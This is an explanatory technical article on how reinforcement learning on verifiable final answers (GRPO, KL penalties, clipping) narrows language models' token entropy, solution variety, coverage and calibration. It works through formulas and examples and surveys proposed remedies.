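# How reinforcement on final answers narrows what language models explore and attend to

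## Training on final answers and the ways a model can narrow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and computer code. The model writes out a solution, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and the training makes solutions like the successful ones more probable. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method widely known in 2025, received a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an outcome reward. (A process reward, by contrast, scores the individual reasoning steps.)

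Reinforcement on final answers produces large gains in accuracy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a rise from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. Researchers disagree about what is lost in exchange. A model that has learned one reliable way to reach an answer may stop producing the others. It may stop solving problems that it used to solve once in twenty tries, express more confidence than its accuracy warrants, or ignore parts of a prompt that seem irrelevant to the answer. "Loss of diversity" can mean almost any of these, but they are separate claims and each needs its own measurement.

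### From a group of attempts to changed probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe this process in reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

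Because the model samples tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so changing the probability of one early token, such as one that starts an algebraic solution instead of a geometric one, can make a whole family of solutions common or rare.

RLVR makes use of this variation. For each training problem the policy produces a group of complete responses, or rollouts, and the checker marks each one. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout: how much better its reward is than the average for the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this purpose, the advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is

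$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The optimizer then changes the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lower it for the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. (*DAPO* gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0. The advantages come out the same, since the formula removes the shift and the scale.)

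The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Because an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the update reinforces even the blunders in a correct rollout that happened not to matter. It also makes a promising and unusual approach less likely when an arithmetic slip at the end leads to a wrong answer.

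The rarer the success, the harder the push on it. With one correct rollout in eight, that rollout's advantage would be 2.65; with seven correct, each would get only 0.38. The size of the whole update for a prompt behaves differently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with *k* correct rollouts the update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

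where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the wrong rollouts more probable. The multiplier σ is 0.43 in the example, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four of the eight are correct, and is zero when all eight are correct or all eight are wrong. In a unanimous group every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches nothing.

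Such silent groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% on a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, based on recorded solve rates. *DAPO* samples extra prompts and discards those whose groups are silent. Whether silent groups are kept or discarded, the model gets no signal from a problem where all its attempts fail. Its probabilities on that problem can still change, because updates from other problems change the same parameters.

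GRPO has two restraints on how far the policy travels. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change, relative to its old value, before the objective stops rewarding further change. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model (the model as it stood before the reinforcement began). Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, write the resulting goal as maximizing

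$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y))$ over responses *y* that the current policy π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the base model rarely gave. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. Published RLVR runs therefore differ in how strongly they penalise departure from the base model, which is one reason to be careful about pooling their results.

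### Measuring variety, success and confidence

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probabilities. At one position it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

summed over the vocabulary. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69; a 99–1 split gives 0.06; certainty gives 0. Papers usually report the average over all positions in the sampled responses, and they speak of entropy collapse when training drives that average very low. The average is an odd quantity, because most positions offer hardly any choice. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a small Qwen model (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models) before any RLVR. At 63% of positions a single token already held at least 99% of the probability. One can also define entropy over whole responses, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration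 vs Exploitation*, do. That comes closer to what people mean by variety, but nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice it too needs an estimate.

For success, the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct. If the samples are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, so it amounts to average pass@k at a large *k*.

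Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Take two problems. The base model solves the easier one with probability 0.30 and the harder one with probability 0.05. After training the figures are 0.90 and 0. Averaged over the two problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
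| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer. The base model overtakes it at five attempts, and with 64 it solves nearly everything, while the trained model still solves only one of the two problems. Pass@64 has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because putting the trained model's mean accuracy of 0.45 into the formula would give practically 100%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to illustrate what they believe RLVR does to real models.

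The zero probability in the example is an idealization. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that at an astronomically large *k* even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. If the trained model solved the harder problem with probability 0.01 instead of 0, its average pass@64 would be 74%, and at a thousand attempts the gap to the base model would almost disappear. A claim that the model can no longer solve a problem therefore always applies only to a given number of attempts.

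A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Confidence can be measured as a figure in the model's output, the probability the model assigns to its answer, or the share of its samples that agree, and these three measures can differ. Suppose the base model in the example has 30% and 5% confidence on the two problems, and the trained model has 90% confidence on both. The trained model is right more often, 45% of the time compared with 17.5%, but it is overconfident, whereas the base model is perfectly calibrated.

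### Five kinds of narrowing

With these measures in hand, the possible losses come apart into five:

- Token choices. The policy puts more of its probability on fewer tokens at each position, and average entropy falls.
- Solution routes. Fewer distinct methods or ideas appear among the responses to one prompt. Researchers compare the meanings of sampled responses, or count distinct final answers as a rough proxy.
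- Problems solvable at all, which coverage measures.
- Expressed confidence. It rises to a uniformly high level and stops separating right answers from wrong ones.
- Context used. Information in the prompt that looks irrelevant to the answer stops affecting the response, even where it ought to.

A model's wording can become more varied while its content becomes less so. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. On a story-writing task, their measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final "Think" model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

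A model can also lose variety in meaning without losing coverage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 16 responses from the final models contained the equivalent of only 1.3 distinct ones, yet every version in the family, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring variety, so for those models the 1.3 figure describes only the written-up answers, and the reasoning may have been more varied. Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model's outputs also become more alike when it stops making many different mistakes. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct responses only. They found that 83% of the decline remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

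Entropy provides some information about coverage. Park and colleagues trained one small model under 15 clipping settings and found that runs with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32 on GSM8K, while average accuracy showed no clear trend with entropy. This is a correlation on one model and one easy benchmark, so I would not use it to estimate coverage from entropy.

Confidence is even less closely tied to coverage. A model that fails the harder problem 64 times out of 64 has zero coverage whether it gives the same wrong answer each time or says each time that it is unsure. Testing the use of context requires a different kind of experiment, because entropy and pass@k describe responses to a fixed prompt. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the responses change. A high-entropy policy can give the same broad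 spread of responses before and after the change, while a nearly deterministic one can switch from one answer to another.

### Which comparison isolates the reward

The easiest experiment is to compare a released reasoning model with its base model. This does not isolate the effect of the outcome reward, because companies usually apply several kinds of training between the two. Olmo 3 Think first learned to imitate worked solutions from two other models, then was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally went through RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on average over 15 tasks, the imitation stage removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, the preference stage removed another 4%, and RLVR restored 4%. Someone who compared only the first and last models would see a 62% loss and might well blame RLVR. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model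 to RLVR kept 93% of the variety. RLVR can still reduce variety substantially from some starting points. In the "Instruct" line, which had more variety left to lose, the RLVR stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

Pairs of models that differ only by RLVR are better evidence, but they are harder to find. Lyu (2026) had to reject twelve candidates when looking for such pairs in *Same Answer, New Box*. Even with these pairs, scoring can distort the comparison, because RLVR on mathematics teaches a model to put its final answer in a box, where many scoring programs look for it. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, a program that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 percentage points from training, while one that read the answer anywhere in the response showed a gain of 9.8 points from the same responses. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82%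 of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the change in format. In a test of coverage, reading only the box would miss problems that the base model had solved, and so hide narrowing. This error matters much less for written mathematics answers, which both models nearly always box.

A pair of this kind shows the combined effect of the prompts, sampling, clipping and reward used in RLVR. Isolating the effect of the reward requires two runs that start from the same model and use the same data and settings, but different rewards. A useful control is a coin-flip reward, which Chen and colleagues define as 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the response. Because this reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, any changes in the coin-flip run can't be attributed to rewarding correctness.

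*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable checkers, reports that true rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points, while random rewards, the control, raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chen and colleagues disagree that this fully explains the gains, since they found that random rewards improved Llama models too.

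Park and colleagues' most important finding for narrowing is that random rewards, under the usual clipping settings, lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Some of the fall in entropy during RLVR must therefore come from the algorithm. True rewards seem to add to the fall, because when the upper clipping limit was removed, entropy fell under true rewards but rose under random ones. However, the random-reward run used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the true-reward run used one with 3 billion, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

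## Why the training objective concentrates probability on a few solutions

An outcome reward does not encourage a model to keep more than one way of solving a problem. A policy that always answers correctly gets an average reward of 1 whether it uses one method or fifty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses maximizes the RLVR objective. Which of these policies training produces depends on the KL penalty, if there is one, and otherwise on the path that training happens to take.

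### The optimum with a KL penalty

The penalized objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting that into the objective leaves

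$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Perfect training therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

A problem might have two correct solutions, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. It answers wrongly the rest of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, each correct solution gets a multiplier of $e^{10}$, about 22,026.

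| | Reference | After multiplying | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commoner correct solution | 0.09 | 1,982.4 | 0.8996 |
| Rarer correct solution | 0.01 | 220.3 | 0.1000 |
| Wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.0004 |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 99.96%. The commoner solution is still nine times as probable as the rarer one, but the rarer one is now ten times as probable as it was. Someone who draws 16 responses would see it at least once 81% of the time, up from 15%. (A "solution" can also stand for a whole family of differently worded responses, because every response in the family gets the same multiplier.)

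Any response with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at this optimum, so the optimum loses no coverage. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore presents the same formula as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is correct, but it allows probabilities far too small to matter.

### Weak penalties and unequal rewards

In the ratio of two responses, *Z* cancels:

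$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the more common solution earns an extra 0.1 in reward, perhaps for tidier formatting. At β = 0.1, the ratio of its probability to the rarer solution's grows by a factor of *e*, from 9:1 to about 24:1. At β = 0.01, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, to about 198,000:1. If the rarer solution gets the extra reward instead, the more common one is still 3.3 times as likely at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the rarer one becomes about 2,400 times as likely.

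*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument on this ratio. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely responses more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. With a weak penalty, the target distribution therefore puts nearly all its probability on one response whenever rewards differ at all. Rewards learned from human preferences usually do differ, and they can favour familiar-sounding text.

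In RLVR, correct answers usually have equal rewards. The exponential factor is then 1 at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct solution relative to a common one. If the reference model gives one correct solution much more probability than another, the target distribution does too.

When rewards are equal, the penalized objective preserves the reference model's imbalance between responses without adding to it, but it does create an imbalance when rewards differ and the penalty is weak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the later conference version, conclude that the objective itself induces the collapse, whatever the algorithm. This is too strong for equal rewards. They count a target as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability.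 A 9:1 split arguably fails that test, but the reference model had the same split before training.

An experiment in the same paper points to a further cause. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned the same reward if the format was right. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs produced only a single number by the end. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. According to the formula, the base model's odds should have survived training, but these runs did not preserve them, and any run that settled on 2 had reversed them.

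The penalty does little to prevent such a collapse. In the worked example, a policy that splits its probability 9:1 between the correct solutions has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the reference model, while one that drops the rarer solution entirely has a divergence of 2.41. The extra penalty is about 0.01 of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.0001 at β = 0.001, so a little noise in training could easily outweigh it.

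GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), rescales the rewards. Among the good responses in a batch, it takes the one with the highest reference probability, *z*, as an anchor. Every good response *y* then receives

$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the example, the reward for the rarer solution would be 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or 1.22, and the two solutions would be equally probable at the optimum. With this change, the model learned a nearly even split in many runs on the 1-or-2 task.

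The results on more realistic tasks are modest. For a small chat model trained with a learned reward, the better variant of MARA gave 4.62 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. The average distance in meaning between answers was no better than GRPO's 0.193 and remained below the 0.220 measured before training. On a drug-design task, MARA produced 6,834 unique good molecules, compared with 6,569 for the baseline. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test MARA on mathematical reasoning. The bonus also equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, so a solution method that allows many wordings would still get more total probability than one that allows few.

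### Is collapse inevitable without the penalty?

Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty, and their outcome depends on the dynamics of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a stripped-down case in which every possible outcome *i* has its own adjustable score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Let *J* be the average reward and $a_i = r_i - J$ the advantage. The slope of *J* with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i a_i$, so under smooth gradient ascent

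$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because an outcome contributes to the update only as often as the policy samples it. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Sinha and colleagues conclude that probability ratios diverge exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, regardless of exploration, entropy regularization or the optimization algorithm.

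For two correct answers with a reward of 1, both advantages equal 1 − *J*, and the right-hand side becomes

$$(1-J)(p_i - p_j)$$

The commoner answer does always gain. But *J* is now the total accuracy, so 1 − *J* is the error rate, and the drift slows down as training succeeds. Integrating the equation from the starting point of the earlier example, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome, gives:

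| Accuracy | Commoner : rarer | Probability of the rarer solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 : 1 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 25 : 1 | 0.019 |
| 90% | 73 : 1 | 0.012 |
| 99% | 238 : 1 | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 755 : 1 | 0.001 |

Late in training, each tenfold reduction in errors takes about ten times as long and multiplies the ratio by only about 3.2. The ratio therefore grows roughly with the square root of training time, far slower than exponential growth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the timing but not the values in the table. Complete collapse would require endless training, but at 99% accuracy the rarer solution has less than half its original probability, whereas the KL-penalized optimum would have raised it tenfold.

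The claim that collapse does not depend on regularization also needs qualifying, because adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the 9:1 ratio. In their discussion, Sinha and colleagues themselves say more cautiously that such terms oppose and soften collapse.

The choice of algorithm also matters. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training with a different geometry, in which an outcome's relative growth depends only on its advantage, not on its probability. Equally correct answers then keep their ratio, so GRPO does not systematically favor any of them. But in finite batches, some answers appear by chance more often than their probabilities predict, and nothing corrects the error. The probabilities drift randomly until one answer or a small subset dominates, much as neutral gene variants become fixed in a small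 population.

Lochab and colleagues observed this kind of symmetry breaking in a simulation with three correct outputs. Even when all the outputs started with equal probability, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the correct outputs. They also point out that recovery gets harder as a solution becomes rare. A solution with probability 0.01 appears in 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts, and one with probability 0.001 in only 0.8%. A solution that doesn't appear gets no reinforcement, while updates that favour the other correct solutions reduce its probability.

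In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study the same sort of simplified problem, with several equally good actions and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE converge on a single good action, and that with the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the probabilities of the good actions in their initial proportions, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts.

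### Rewarding rare answers more

If the common answer's advantage comes from its frequency, dividing rewards by that frequency can remove it. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward $r_i$ by its probability $p_i$. In their simplified setting, the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the original rewards, so two equally correct answers each end up at 50%.

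The algorithm estimates $p_i$ from the group of rollouts. Suppose five of eight rollouts give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B, and two are wrong. A's reward becomes 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and B's becomes 8, and the group mean is 2. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are −0.17 for A, +2.54 for B and −0.85 for the wrong answers, so the update makes A slightly less probable even though it is correct. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps the bonus for rare answers from becoming extreme.

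Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. In two dimensions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the scaled version covered them all and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

The results on HypoSpace are stronger evidence for language models. This benchmark contains problems with a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some observations. Starting from a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid answers that the trained models recovered:

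| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gain depends on the settings. With groups of only four rollouts, recovery on causal graphs was 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO.

On a molecule-design task, the method found 7,371 unique molecules above the reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established molecule-design algorithm. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. The method used GRPO instead of REINVENT and also added the scaling, so some of the gain may come from the change of algorithm.

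The method is much less useful for a typical mathematics problem, which has only one correct final answer. If outcomes are defined as final answers, a rare proof and a common proof of the same result get the same bonus. Sinha and colleagues found that their policy on a grid still collapsed to a few representative paths within each outcome. Lochab and colleagues instead penalize an uneven distribution over the correct responses. Their method improved pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points.

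### Replacing the usual KL divergence

Another proposal, from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, keeps the reward but replaces the usual penalty, the reverse KL, with one based on the forward KL. The paper argues that the reverse KL makes policies settle on the first good solution they find. The reverse KL averages over the current policy's responses, so it leaves out solutions the policy has stopped producing. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero.

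GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this intuition. The reverse KL picks out one mode when the model is too simple to fit the whole target, they argue, but a flexible model can match a target with several modes under either divergence. They also derive the optimum for a forward-KL penalty,

$$\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the worked example at β = 0.1, this gives 0.82 for the commoner solution, 0.09 for the rarer one and 0.09 for wrong answers. The ratio between the correct solutions is still 9:1. The forward KL has also preserved a good many wrong answers, because they made up most of what the reference model produced.

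Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid that problem by applying the penalty only to prompts that the initial model nearly always solves. They identify these prompts before training by drawing eight responses to each prompt from the initial model. Training on these prompts ignores the reward and only penalizes the policy for moving away from the initial model's correct responses, which works like rehearsal of what the model could already do. On the harder prompts, the policy trains on the reward with no penalty.

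A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on the Bird benchmark to write database queries in SQL. Spider is a different SQL benchmark, and the mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Model | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
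| Forward KL with rehearsal | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon with rehearsal | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. On Bird, forward and reverse KL did equally well, and every trained model still scored below the starting model. Rehearsal showed its advantage on tasks outside the training data, which looks more like protection against forgetting than a better balance among solutions to the same problem.

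The method also changes which prompts carry a penalty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of divergence. Within the method, however, Li and colleagues found that pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as the divergence moved closer to the forward KL. The strength of the penalty also mattered. Reducing the Jensen–Shannon weight from 0.2 to 0.01 lowered pass@16 on Bird to 68.1%, almost to GRPO's level.

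### From the equations to a real language model

The KL-penalized optimum describes where perfect training would end, but published runs stop well before that and may not follow the intended objective. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects differentiate an estimate of the KL in a way that generally gives the wrong gradient. Other implementations leave out how an early token affects later ones, so they compute only part of the gradient.

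*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) gives another reason why GRPO departs from the formula. The algorithm divides the reward by its standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty, so the penalty loses relative weight as the policy concentrates on one output. With rewards of 1 and 0 and an accuracy of 99%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.01. The smaller effective β wouldn't change the ratio between equally rewarded solutions, but it would magnify the effect of any difference in reward.

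The largest simplification in the equations is that each outcome has its own score, whereas all of a language model's responses to all prompts depend on the same parameters. This is how training on SQL could change the Llama model's results in mathematics. Two solutions to one problem may also share most of their tokens. If they diverge late, reinforcing the more frequent solution makes their shared beginning more probable, which can make the rarer solution more probable too. If they diverge at the first step, the same update can lower the probability of every solution that starts like the rarer one. The equations for isolated outcomes do not include this difference, which depends on the probabilities of individual tokens where the solutions diverge.

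## How token entropy falls during training and what slows it

Where two solutions diverge, the model selects one of several possible next tokens, and each RLVR update changes their probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across those tokens. In most published runs without measures to preserve entropy, average token entropy drops steeply in the first few hundred updates and then stays low. Researchers disagree about what causes the drop and whether preventing it improves the model.

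### A common token and a rare one

A token's logit is the score that the softmax turns into its probability. If an update changes the logit of each token *v* by a small amount Δz(v), the entropy at that position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\,(\log\pi(v)+H)\,\Delta z(v) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\Delta z)$$

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when the tokens that were already probable get the larger increases, and entropy then falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, add a second step. In a simplified version of the training algorithm, a token's logit rises in proportion to its advantage, so the change in entropy should follow the covariance between log-probability and advantage.

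Suppose that the model starts an algebraic solution with one token 90% of the time and a geometric solution with another token 10% of the time. If only the algebraic solution works, the average reward is 0.9, so the common token has an advantage of +0.1 and the rare one −0.9. If only the geometric solution works, the rare token has +0.9 and the common one −0.1. An update that adds half the advantage to each logit gives:

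| | Common token succeeds | Rare token succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance | +0.198 | −0.198 |
| Predicted entropy change | −0.099 | +0.099 |
| Actual entropy, starting from 0.325 | 0.236 | 0.431 |
| New probability of the common token | 93.7% | 84.5% |

Entropy also falls when a rare token leads to a wrong answer and loses probability, and it rises when a common token does. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Their explanation is that the model's most probable tokens are often the right ones, so training mostly makes them even more probable.

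The process is self-reinforcing. In the first column, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group choose the common token rises from 43% to 59% after a single update. Losing the rare token does no harm on this problem, because here it leads to a wrong answer. But all prompts share the same parameters, so the update may also make the geometric opening rarer on a problem where it would have worked.

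*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to small-scale reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became more alike, and learning stalled because similar rollouts earned similar rewards. Verma treats the loss of entropy and the loss of advantages as a single failure. That fits this run, but a group's advantages also vanish without any failure when the model has mastered the problem.

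High-entropy positions tend to be where the reasoning can change direction. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found higher entropy on words such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where a Qwen model checked its own work. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, cut responses short at high- and low-entropy positions and sampled 64 new continuations from each cut. With a small Qwen model, continuations from high-entropy positions were more likely to change the outcome, whether the original response was right or wrong. When the original was wrong, the model reached the right answer 16.3% of the time from high-entropy positions and 7.0% of the time from low-entropy ones. When the original was right, it did so 39.0% of the time from high-entropy positions and 57.8% of the time from low-entropy ones.

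### Does higher accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. The relation between a model's score *R* and its entropy *H* closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the training data but hardly on the algorithm. With constants estimated from the first 36 updates, the equation predicted the scores over the next 200 updates to within about one percentage point.

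At zero entropy, $e^H$ is 1 and the score is $b - a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this score as a ceiling. In their account, the model gains accuracy by losing entropy, so it can't improve further once the entropy is gone. On this curve, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.5 and loses 73% of it has made 78% of its possible gain, so the two percentages above are nearly the same finding. The ceiling would also be predictable early in a run.

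The fit is less informative about cause, because accuracy rises steadily and entropy falls steadily in an ordinary run, and a smooth curve can relate any two such quantities. A better test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its entropy before training, 0.366. Whenever entropy was below this target, they included the bonus in the training objective and increased its weight by a fixed step. When entropy was above the target, they removed the bonus and reduced its weight. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

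Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, although Cui and colleagues' equation predicts no gain when entropy returns to its starting level. Ordinary GRPO, whose entropy ended at 0.018, reached 45.0%. The equation may still describe runs without entropy control, which are the runs that Cui and colleagues fitted, but the gains here did not require a net loss of entropy. The extra entropy also made little difference to accuracy, since 0.4 points is a small gap on tests of this size.

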